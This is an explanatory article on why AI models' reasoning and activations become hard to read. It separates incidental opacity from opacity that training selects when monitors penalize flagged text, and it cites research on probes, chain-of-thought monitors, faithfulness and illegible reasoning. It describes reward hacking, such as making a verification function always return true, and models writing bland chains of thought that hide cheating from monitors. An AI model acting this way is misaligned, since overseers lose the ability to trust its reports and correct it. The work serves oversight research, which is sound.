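# Incidental and selected opacity in AI models: how to tell by-products of training from learned hiding

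## What is the difference between opacity that happens and opacity that is selected?

An AI model is opaque to a reader, human or machine, when that reader cannot recover from the model's text or internal numbers the information needed to predict the model's behaviour. Opacity therefore depends on the reader as well as the model, since a mathematician may follow reasoning that a layperson cannot. Opacity is incidental if the model is hard to read because nothing in training depended on anyone reading it, and selected if training rewarded the model for evading a particular reader. The two kinds can look the same, but they warrant different amounts of trust in what the reader reports.

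### What there is to read

The models discussed here are large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more of it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. Everything the model works out passes through its activations, but they are hard to interpret. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) gives the example of the word "elephant". The word means much the same in any model's text, but two models with similar outputs may represent the concept with entirely different activations.

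A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, which is its working-out before the answer. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a working memory, which a model needs for any task with enough steps in series. The paper adds that this guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, and the incriminating part may still be elsewhere.

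Models first learn by predicting human writing, which is why their reasoning starts out in ordinary language. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever the model did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For reasoning models, the grader usually scores only the final answer, but the adjustment affects the whole attempt, including the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues describe this process as a search for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more likely. The search doesn't account for whether the developers would approve of how the model got there. If the grading has a flaw, attempts that exploit it score well and become more common, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might make a verification function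 return "true" for every input and receive full marks.

Two sorts of automated reader try to catch this kind of thing. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula for the simplest version, the linear probe:

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j in one chosen layer, and w is a list of weights the probe learned from labelled examples. The probe adds a constant, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed its activations. Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

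A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour. It is often an ordinary language model prompted with what to look for. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues distinguish monitors by whether they see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Showing a monitor only the chain of thought is the best way to find out how informative that text is, though OpenAI generally shows its monitors everything.

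When the grader looks only at answers, neither a model's activations nor its chain of thought has to meet any standard of its own. Both are worth reading because, as Korbak and colleagues note, they can then contain things that training punishes in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

### Faithful, legible, monitorable

Researchers often call reasoning text faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. Baker and colleagues think this asks too much, since probably only the full set of activations could meet the standard, and nobody has an independent record of the "true" process to check against. They instead define faithfulness with respect to a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether its code cheats the tests. The text is faithful with respect to that property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting it. A chain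 of thought can therefore be faithful about cheating while leaving out everything about why the model chose one algorithm over another.

Legibility is whether a given reader can understand the text. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the property from what it reads. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls monitorability two-sided because it depends on both the model and the monitor. A monitor that relies on the text needs the text to be both faithful and legible.

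In a hiring example from Baker and colleagues, a model compares the résumés of Sally and Tim, finds Sally better qualified, and recommends Tim because it is biased against women. A monitor has to decide whether the decision was sexist. The model happens to write sometimes in English and sometimes in French, and the monitor can read only English. If the bias appears in English, the monitor catches it. If it appears in French, the text is faithful but illegible to this monitor, though a bilingual one would catch it. If the text never mentions the bias, no monitor can find it there. Worse, the text may give a respectable but false reason for choosing Tim. Baker and colleagues reserve the word "obfuscating" for text like this, which misleads the monitor so that it does worse than guessing. Text can be both faithful and obfuscating if it contains the real reason in a disguised form.

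This gives a way to diagnose some failures. If one monitor fails to predict the property but another succeeds using the same text, the information must have been in the text, so the text was faithful but illegible to the first monitor. If every monitor built so far fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that nobody has yet learned to read. Baker and colleagues accept that the cause is then undecided.

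The argument needs a bit of care in use, because the successful monitor must have got its answer from the chain of thought and from nowhere else. A monitor that also sees the task might guess that a model will cheat simply because the task is very hard. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, deal with this by subtracting the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and Y for the property. They prove that the accuracy left over, δ, obeys

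0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. When it is zero, the text is worthless for predicting this property, however clever the monitor. (Having some information is a lower bar than faithfulness in Baker's sense, which requires all of it.)

The same paper divides the shortfall of real monitors into two parts. An "information gap" arises when the monitor misjudges what the model will do, given the text. An "elicitation error" arises when the monitor could work out what the model will do but fails to recognise it as something it was supposed to flag. An example from Baker and colleagues looks like an elicitation error. Their monitor detected that a coding model had skipped a test, but treated the test as covering only optional features and let it pass. Nothing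 was wrong with the text, so a missed case alone is not evidence about the text or about what training did to it. Anwar and colleagues also note that a copy of the monitored model has no information gap when it interprets that model's text, which makes it an obvious candidate for the second monitor in Baker's argument.

A chain of thought can also be easy to read and still leave out much of how the model reached its answer. In one of Anwar's experiments, a model learned to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The reward used a flawed grader and no monitor. Another language model then rated the chains of thought from 0 to 4. They scored 4.0 for legibility and about 1.0 for coverage, or how much of the reasoning behind the answer they contained.

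### Would it be there anyway?

None of these terms describes how the opacity arose. A chain of thought in French is illegible to the English-only monitor whether the model drifted into French by accident or switched because writing in English had lowered its reward. The test is whether the opacity would still have appeared in the same training run if getting past the reader had earned nothing. If so, it is incidental. If it spread because escaping the reader, or the reader's objection, raised the reward, it is selected. The reader can be a probe, a monitor, a human rater, or anything else whose objection lowers the reward.

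Opacity is easiest to classify when training puts no pressure on readability in either direction. The grader scores only the answers, so the reasoning text can drift. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, compares this drift to the way the languages of isolated populations diverge. He adds that it might not go far, because developers typically penalize the model for straying from its earlier habits and the model still has to produce answers that people understand. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier training runs and found no material decline, but cautioned that much larger runs could turn out differently. Any drift that does occur under these conditions is incidental, because training did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning.

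Developers may also train directly on the chain of thought for some other purpose, most commonly to shorten it, since every token costs money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, and had a language model score its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on a combination of coverage and legibility. Over 200 training steps, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad test of knowledge. These losses are real but modest, and they count as incidental because a reader's objections did not affect the reward. A length penalty applies equally to a token that reveals a cheat and to one that carries a digit in a sum.

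Selected opacity requires a reward for not being flagged. In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at a hard coding task. One solves it honestly, two fail, four cheat and admit it in the chain of thought, and one cheats but writes a bland chain of thought that doesn't mention it. Passing the tests earns 1 point. A common training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, here 0.75, so every cheat scores 0.25 above average and the bland text has no advantage over the candid text. If an attempt also loses 1 point when a monitor flags its chain of thought, the candid cheats fall to zero and the average falls to 0.25. The bland cheat then scores 0.75 above average and the candid ones 0.25 below it, so training favours the bland text.

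The penalty does not necessarily produce hiding, because the honest solution earns exactly as much reward as the bland cheat. Which one spreads depends on which the model can more easily find and repeat. In coding experiments by Baker and colleagues, both spread. The model cheated less under such a penalty, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating that remained.

Some arrangements are harder to classify. OpenAI has used its monitor's flags to find and fix flaws in its training tasks. The reward includes no penalty for being flagged, but engineers close the loopholes that the monitor catches, while exploits it misses continue to be rewarded. Evading the monitor therefore still leads to more reward, so by the counterfactual test any opacity that spread in this way would be selected. Baker and colleagues describe this pressure as very slight and had found no evidence of an effect.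 Korbak and colleagues mention that the chain of thought may also come under indirect pressure when people who rate a model's answers can see it, because their preferences about the reasoning then affect the reward.

A single model can also have both kinds. In the earlier of the two papers by Anwar and colleagues, one environment set hard mathematics problems with a grader that accepted any negative number as correct. Trained with only the task reward, the model learned to write what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Something similar happened in the Lean environment. This looks very much like hiding, but there was no monitor in training to hide from. When the researchers added a reward for passing a monitor, the monitor's accuracy dropped further in both environments, and it also dropped in a third where the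 problem had not arisen before. By the definition, I think the extra drop is selected and the rest is incidental. It may be a mistake to ask which kind of opacity the model has as a whole, since the counterfactual can give different answers for different parts of its opacity.

Selection does not require the model to intend anything. In the eight-attempt example, no attempt involved a plan to deceive the monitor. The texts varied, some variants received less reward, and training made the others more common. A model trained this way could write bland text before cheating without representing the monitor.

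A model might also conceal its reasoning deliberately at run time because it concludes from its situation that someone is reading it, even if disguise had never earned it anything in training. The counterfactual test doesn't handle this well, because no reward produced the concealment, yet the gaps would fall exactly where the monitor was looking. As of October 2025, Schulz knew of no model that had encoded its reasoning without being told or trained to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some evidence on whether models could. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models instructions about their own chains of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words, and compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Telling the models about a monitor raised compliance slightly. Those models predate the current generation, and following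 a rule about lowercase letters is a rough stand-in for hiding a plan. A low score is also reassuring only about deliberate concealment. Selection works on whatever variation occurs between attempts, and OpenAI warns that direct pressure on the chain of thought could degrade monitorability even if models remain bad at controlling it.

### Why a clean report can mean less

Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts involve cheating, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. Among the attempts it passes as clean, about 1.1% are cheats, so the clean report has told the overseer a good deal. Now suppose that training has rewarded the model for going unflagged, and the monitor catches only 5% of cheats. About 9.5% of the clean attempts are now cheats, which is barely better than having no monitor. (The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic is general.)

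When opacity is incidental, developers have a fair chance of knowing whether they can rely on a monitor. Drift and brevity make a monitor miss things for reasons that may be unrelated to what it is meant to detect, so a catch rate measured on known cases may well hold for similar ones. When opacity is selected, training has been pushing that catch rate down. A rate measured before the training, or on another model, no longer applies, and the missing information concentrates around the property the monitor checks, while text about everything else can stay clear.

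General readability scores may therefore miss the problem. In Anwar's mathematics environment, adding the monitor to the reward raised the average coverage score from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4 and barely changed legibility, but the monitor became less accurate. Some of the rise in coverage may reflect a change in what the model was doing as well as in how it wrote. Still, someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the chains of thought had become easier to oversee.

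This difference is a tendency, since incidental opacity can also hide exactly what a monitor most needs to see, as it did in that same environment before any monitor entered the reward. A near-zero monitor reading also doesn't show that selection has taken place. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found such readings in training runs where the final share of cheating ranged from about 9% to about 97%. For one of their monitors, the cause was a mismatch between where they had validated it and where they read it during training, not evasion.

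## Why are models hard to read even when nothing rewards hiding?

Incidental opacity has ordinary causes, some in the way networks store information and others in the way models use their written reasoning.

### More features than neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains neurons, units that each output one number per token. A network would be easiest to read if every concept had its own neuron, with one firing for the colour red and another for dog snouts. Some neurons in image models do behave like this. In language models, researchers mostly found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

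*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic explanation. It calls a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", a feature, and treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, but a reading of one feature then also picks up traces of others, which is called interference. Storing features this way is called superposition, and it is useful when features are sparse (rarely present), because they then seldom interfere with each other.

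Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of one another, and they have to share one neuron. The network stores

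h = f₁ − f₂

so a positive value means that f₁ is present and a negative value means f₂. To read them back, the decoder uses ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. It recovers f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), and it goes wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, which has probability p². If p is 0.05, this code makes an average of 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 errors per input. A network that gave the neuron to f₁ alone and always reported f₂ as absent would make 0.05, ten times as many.

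A linear decoder does much worse on the same neuron. It can only multiply h by one constant and add another, so it cannot discard the part of the signal that comes from the other feature. It explains at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains about 95% at p = 0.05. A probe with a cut-off, like those that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini, would avoid this problem here, because h exceeds 0.5 only when f₁ is present alone. It may not work when thousands of features overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear probe does not show that the feature is absent.

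### Neurons that share by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, describes a cause of sharing other than scarcity, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Features can come to share a neuron even when the network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A network starts out with random weights, and training strengthens whichever useful connections happen to exist. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and must represent "cat" and "car", which never occur in the same input. By chance, both features start out mostly on neuron A. Cat has weights of 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, and car has −0.8 and 0.6. Training also includes regularisation, here a small penalty on total activation. The penalty reduces the size of every weight by the same amount, while the pressure to represent each feature at full strength scales the weights back up in proportion.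 If the penalty takes 0.1 off each of cat's weights, rescaling brings them to about 0.81 and 0.58. After many repetitions, the smaller weight reaches zero. The same happens to car, so neuron A ends up representing both features, with cat at +1 and car at −1, and neuron B represents neither.

This is the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂ with a spare neuron beside it. A network with one feature on each neuron would be just as accurate, so separating the features would not reduce the training error. It would if cats and cars often appeared together, because the two features would then cancel out. The paper reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as regularisation.

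Features often share a neuron by accident for the same reason that people in a group often share a birthday, which is that even a small group contains many pairs. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs would share one. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a mathematical result that a constant fraction of these collisions can leave polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even when neurons outnumber features.

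Lecomte explained in a forum discussion that regularisation also makes individual neurons special in this set-up, because without it the whole code could be rotated freely. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features start with a neuron each, and rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. Anyone who looks at one neuron at a time will then find a mixture, although the two features' directions are still at right angles and the network has lost no information.

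Superposition and accidental sharing are both incidental by the counterfactual test, because no reader affects the reward in either case. But they may make different features hard to read. Accidental sharing depends on where features happen to start, while superposition puts features into shared space when they are rare. Deception may well be rarer in training data than French or dogs. If so, a probe for deception could get more interference than most probes do, which would look a little like targeted hiding.

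### How much of the mess is in the reader's tools?

Many researchers have worked around polysemantic neurons, mainly by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a larger set of cleaner features. In 2026 several groups went back to studying the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

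Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The essay counts neuron "poles" rather than whole neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative, so neuron A in the cat-and-car example would count as two clean poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% because the models, the tools and the unit of counting all changed.

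Some of the improvement came from changes to the networks. Much early interpretability work used an image classifier called InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used coarser categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If superposition were at work, the small ones should have combined unrelated things instead.

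In other cases the fault was in the tools. One language-model neuron responded to the *Titanic* and also seemed to have various unrelated jobs. Many of these turned out to be places where the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, report a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its triggers, it looks like a jumble, and an automated description of when it activates offers no help. Judged by its effect on the output, it adds the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their effects, they found one contributing two unrelated concepts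 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. (A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.)

Even the choice of test inputs can make a model look disordered. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to involve different concepts may share a word form. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank may be tracking the word "bank".

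The strong version of the claim is still in dispute. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. It also reports that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, but that some are polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so there would be a great deal to read even if every neuron were perfectly readable. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate.

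It is also unclear how much clean neurons would help people who build probes. Probes usually read the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, where it is more needed, but not in the neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that adding a single direction to a model's activations could steer it towards four different tasks, depending on the direction's strength. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. If a direction's meaning depends on its strength and on which other directions are present, a probe that assigns it one fixed meaning will sometimes be wrong.

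All this suggests that some of the apparent disorder in the models came from the limits of the tools used to study them, though nobody has worked out how much. A neuron that researchers could not interpret with one tool in 2023 may be interpretable with another in 2026, even if the model hasn't changed. If a probe fails, it is therefore sensible to try a better one before concluding that training taught the model to evade it.

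### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

Readable neurons would not make the chain of thought any more informative. When the grader scores only the final answer, the expected reward for a question x is

expected reward = sum over all texts z of P(z | x) × P(correct answer | x, z)

where z is the chain of thought. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time whatever it writes beforehand. Every text then earns 0.9 on average, and an honest account of how the model got its answer earns no more than a plausible invention. Training neither rewards nor punishes the connection between text and answer, so the text can follow whatever habits the model already has.

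On harder questions the text does affect the answer, and training favours the texts that help. A helpful text still needn't be an accurate report. William Merrill, a computer scientist, and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text without harming its performance on a formal reasoning task. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told the magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning at all. The point that Korbak and colleagues make about working memory limits this freedom on long tasks, but many questions are not that hard. (Text that has stopped looking like ordinary language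 is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found models writing reasons that could not have been the real ones. They built 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions in which one question reverses the other, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A, so one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked 15 models each question ten times, without planting hints or biases. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about hemispheres and said no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it said no in 126 of 200 attempts, in one of which it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of one another.

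A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type. And the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Those models are now old, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

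Llama 3.1 70B, a model that had only learned to predict text, gave false reasons at a rate of 3.25%, against 2.09% for a related model with further training to follow instructions. The first model had never been trained by reinforcement learning, with or without a monitor, so its false reasons cannot be a learned evasion. Human writing contains many arguments for conclusions already reached, and imitation may be enough to explain the false reasons.

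Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, but they acknowledge that a change in wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts and so honestly reach a different answer. However, they note that models sometimes keep the facts fixed for one version of a question and alter them for the other. Probes could also partly predict from activations, before the reasoning began, which way a model would lean. These findings are decent evidence for rationalization, but not proof.

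In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. Their method, the logit lens, passes intermediate activations through the model's final output step to see which answer those activations make most likely. After each reasoning step, they recorded whether the internal probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3 and whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

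Most of the mismatches that Li and colleagues' detectors flagged (58.0%) were steps where the internal probability barely moved, not steps where the text openly contradicted the internal signal. This suggests that the model had already settled on its answer and kept writing. The researchers tested this by cutting responses short. The final answer was right 7.8 percentage points more often when they cut at one of these steps than when they cut at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps hardly changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Much of this text therefore seems to describe a solution without contributing to it.

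The 58% is a share of flagged mismatches, not the share of all reasoning that is idle. In the responses that the researchers audited, 68.4% of the unfaithful steps triggered more than one detector. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one looks undecided. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which helped to establish tests for reasoning written after a model has reached its answer, notes that such reasoning can still be faithful. A person who decides in a second and then explains the decision may also be giving the true reason.

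Written reasoning tended to improve accuracy more on problems where its timing matched the internal signal less closely. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems, so it may not generalize. On that set, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 got 98.3% of the answers right, even though its text and internal signal agreed on only 32.9% of steps. A model can evidently make good use of its chain of thought even if the text doesn't show when it reached the answer.

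### The level to expect before any pressure to hide

The baseline level of incidental opacity is therefore well above zero, and it varies a great deal. In Li's results, it varies more between problems than between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, agreement between text and internal signal was 4.4% on the planning problems and 89.7% on a broad test of knowledge. Measuring a model on one kind of task before training and another afterwards could therefore show a collapse in readability that the training didn't cause. The comparison needs the same tasks and, given the neuron results, the same reader.

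Ordinary training can also change the kind of opacity. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a model of the same architecture that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1. Among mismatches between the text and the internal signal, the share of steps written after the answer had apparently settled was 57.6% in the first model and 37.4% in the second, while the share of strong disagreements was 7.1% in the first and 28.9% in the second. A monitor tuned to the first model could easily miss more in the second. If the developers had also penalized suspicious reasoning during training, evaluators might have blamed the penalty for the whole change.

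Incidental gaps tend to occur in places we can explain without referring to an overseer. In Arcuschin's experiment, they depended on the wording of the questions and a general bias towards answering yes or no. In the superposition account, they depend on how rare a feature is. A gap that appeared around whatever a particular monitor was checking, and moved when the monitor changed, would be much harder to explain without an overseer.

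Newer models may also be harder to read because they are more capable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Greater ability alone could produce changes like these, because a model that can do more of a task internally has less need to write it down. Researchers who use an older model as their baseline risk mistaking the effects of greater ability for learned hiding.

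## Why do some reasoning models write text that people cannot read?

A chain of thought that gives false reasons is usually still in ordinary language. Some reasoning models also write text that people cannot follow at all, full of invented words, familiar words used in unfamiliar senses, or apparent nonsense. Training can cause this, but so can a fault in the servers that run the model, and such a fault seems to have affected one widely discussed measurement of the problem.

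### A fault in the hosting

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 reasoning models and had GPT-4o grade how illegible their chains of thought were. Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. Claude models' reasoning was much easier to read. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way.

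The clean answers suggested that the models could still write normally, so Jose tested whether the strange text helped them reach those answers. He cut the reasoning off where its legibility fell below a threshold and had the model answer from the text before that point. Accuracy fell by 53%.

That figure is hard to interpret. Cutting the text off also removes whatever would have come afterwards, and the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning, which it may never have done in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that a model can also benefit from writing meaningless tokens, such as the strings of dots in Merrill's work. A loss of accuracy therefore shows that the missing text was useful, but not that it contained thoughts people could not read.

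A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, doubted the R1 result for a different reason. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning was fluent even on long, hard problems, and the nonsense in Jose's examples looked like the output of a badly configured server. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. A misconfigured R1 server can produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of words that looks almost random.

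nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with a different host. The original requests had all gone to a company called Targon, which no longer offered R1. A first attempt used both Novita and Azure, but Azure's responses often ran out of room before they reached an answer, so nostalgebraist repeated the run with Novita alone. As in the original, R1 made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond, without seeing the multiple-choice options.

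The average illegibility score fell from about 4.3 to 2.3. Jose had reported that 29.4% of R1's responses scored above 7, but with Novita none scored above 5 and only three scored exactly 5. The problems GPT-4o listed in those three were repetition, syntax and convoluted chemical names, and nostalgebraist found no gibberish in the run.

Accuracy rose as well. R1 got 40.5% of answers right with Novita and 36.6% with Targon, and the share that were completely wrong was 28.8% with Novita and 40.3% with Targon (the rest were partially correct). On questions where Targon's illegibility score averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so that doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so there is no official version to compare with. But if one of the two deployments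 was damaged, it was very probably Targon's, because it wrote gibberish and got more questions wrong.

Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had noticed that some hosts returned legible reasoning, but OpenRouter labeled those hosts as running R1 at reduced precision, so he assumed they were the degraded ones and excluded them. He now thinks he should have compared the hosts' accuracy. He also mentioned the smaller problem that the grader sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was readable but hard to follow.

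Jose still defends a narrower claim, that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. Novita's better accuracy doesn't refute this, because gibberish could be worse than readable reasoning and still better than none. In another of his experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and accuracy had little overall correlation. nostalgebraist accepted the distinction. He suspects that Targon's gibberish added nothing, but had not tested that. Jose also thinks, without much confidence, that his results for the Qwen models depend less on the host.

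A serving fault can evidently look like an effect of training. Jose's other findings may not rule out such a fault, though they seemed to. An intermittent fault has many more chances to appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer, so it could leave most answers clean. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the fault could also appear to get worse with difficulty. Running the same model on a second host and comparing accuracy as well as legibility is an easy check to make before asking what training did.

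Developers have seen unreadable reasoning in their own training runs too. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which improved readability but slightly lowered performance. Researchers at Meta describe gibberish becoming rarer early in reinforcement learning because it usually lowered the reward. Later, they say, it sometimes became more common because a few gibberish attempts succeeded and training reinforced them. Their account is quoted in the discussion below 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025).

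### What training could do to the text

1a3orn, another pseudonymous writer, lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, and several could operate in the same model. Four of them matter most here.

The strange words may be leftovers that do nothing. Common training algorithms give every token in an attempt the same credit for the result. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem, four succeed and earn 1 point each, and the average is therefore 0.5. By chance, the word "marinade" appears in three of the successes and one of the failures. The word gets a push of 0.5 upwards for each success and 0.5 downwards for the failure, or

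3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1

in its favour, although it contributed nothing. Over enough attempts, the pushes on a useless word should cancel out. But a training run is finite, and luck can make such a word common, much as a neutral mutation can spread through a small population. 1a3orn compares the result to an athlete who won some big games in red socks and now always wears them. Jose prefers a variant in which the words mean nothing but still help a little, perhaps by giving the network more steps in which to compute.

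A second possibility is drift into shorthand. A word slides from its usual sense, or a phrase loses its grammar, and nothing pulls it back. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this into mathematics. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

where P describes the reasoning and answers that people would write, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse π predicts that human writing than P itself does. They prove that if training rewards only correct final answers, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, keeps it below some finite bound.

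The proof shows only that reinforcement learning permits drift, not that it causes it. But in the experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning when the task required behaviour that could not be elicited from the original model. Runs that started from the same model and used the same data also developed different language habits, as one would expect if chance strongly influenced the drift.

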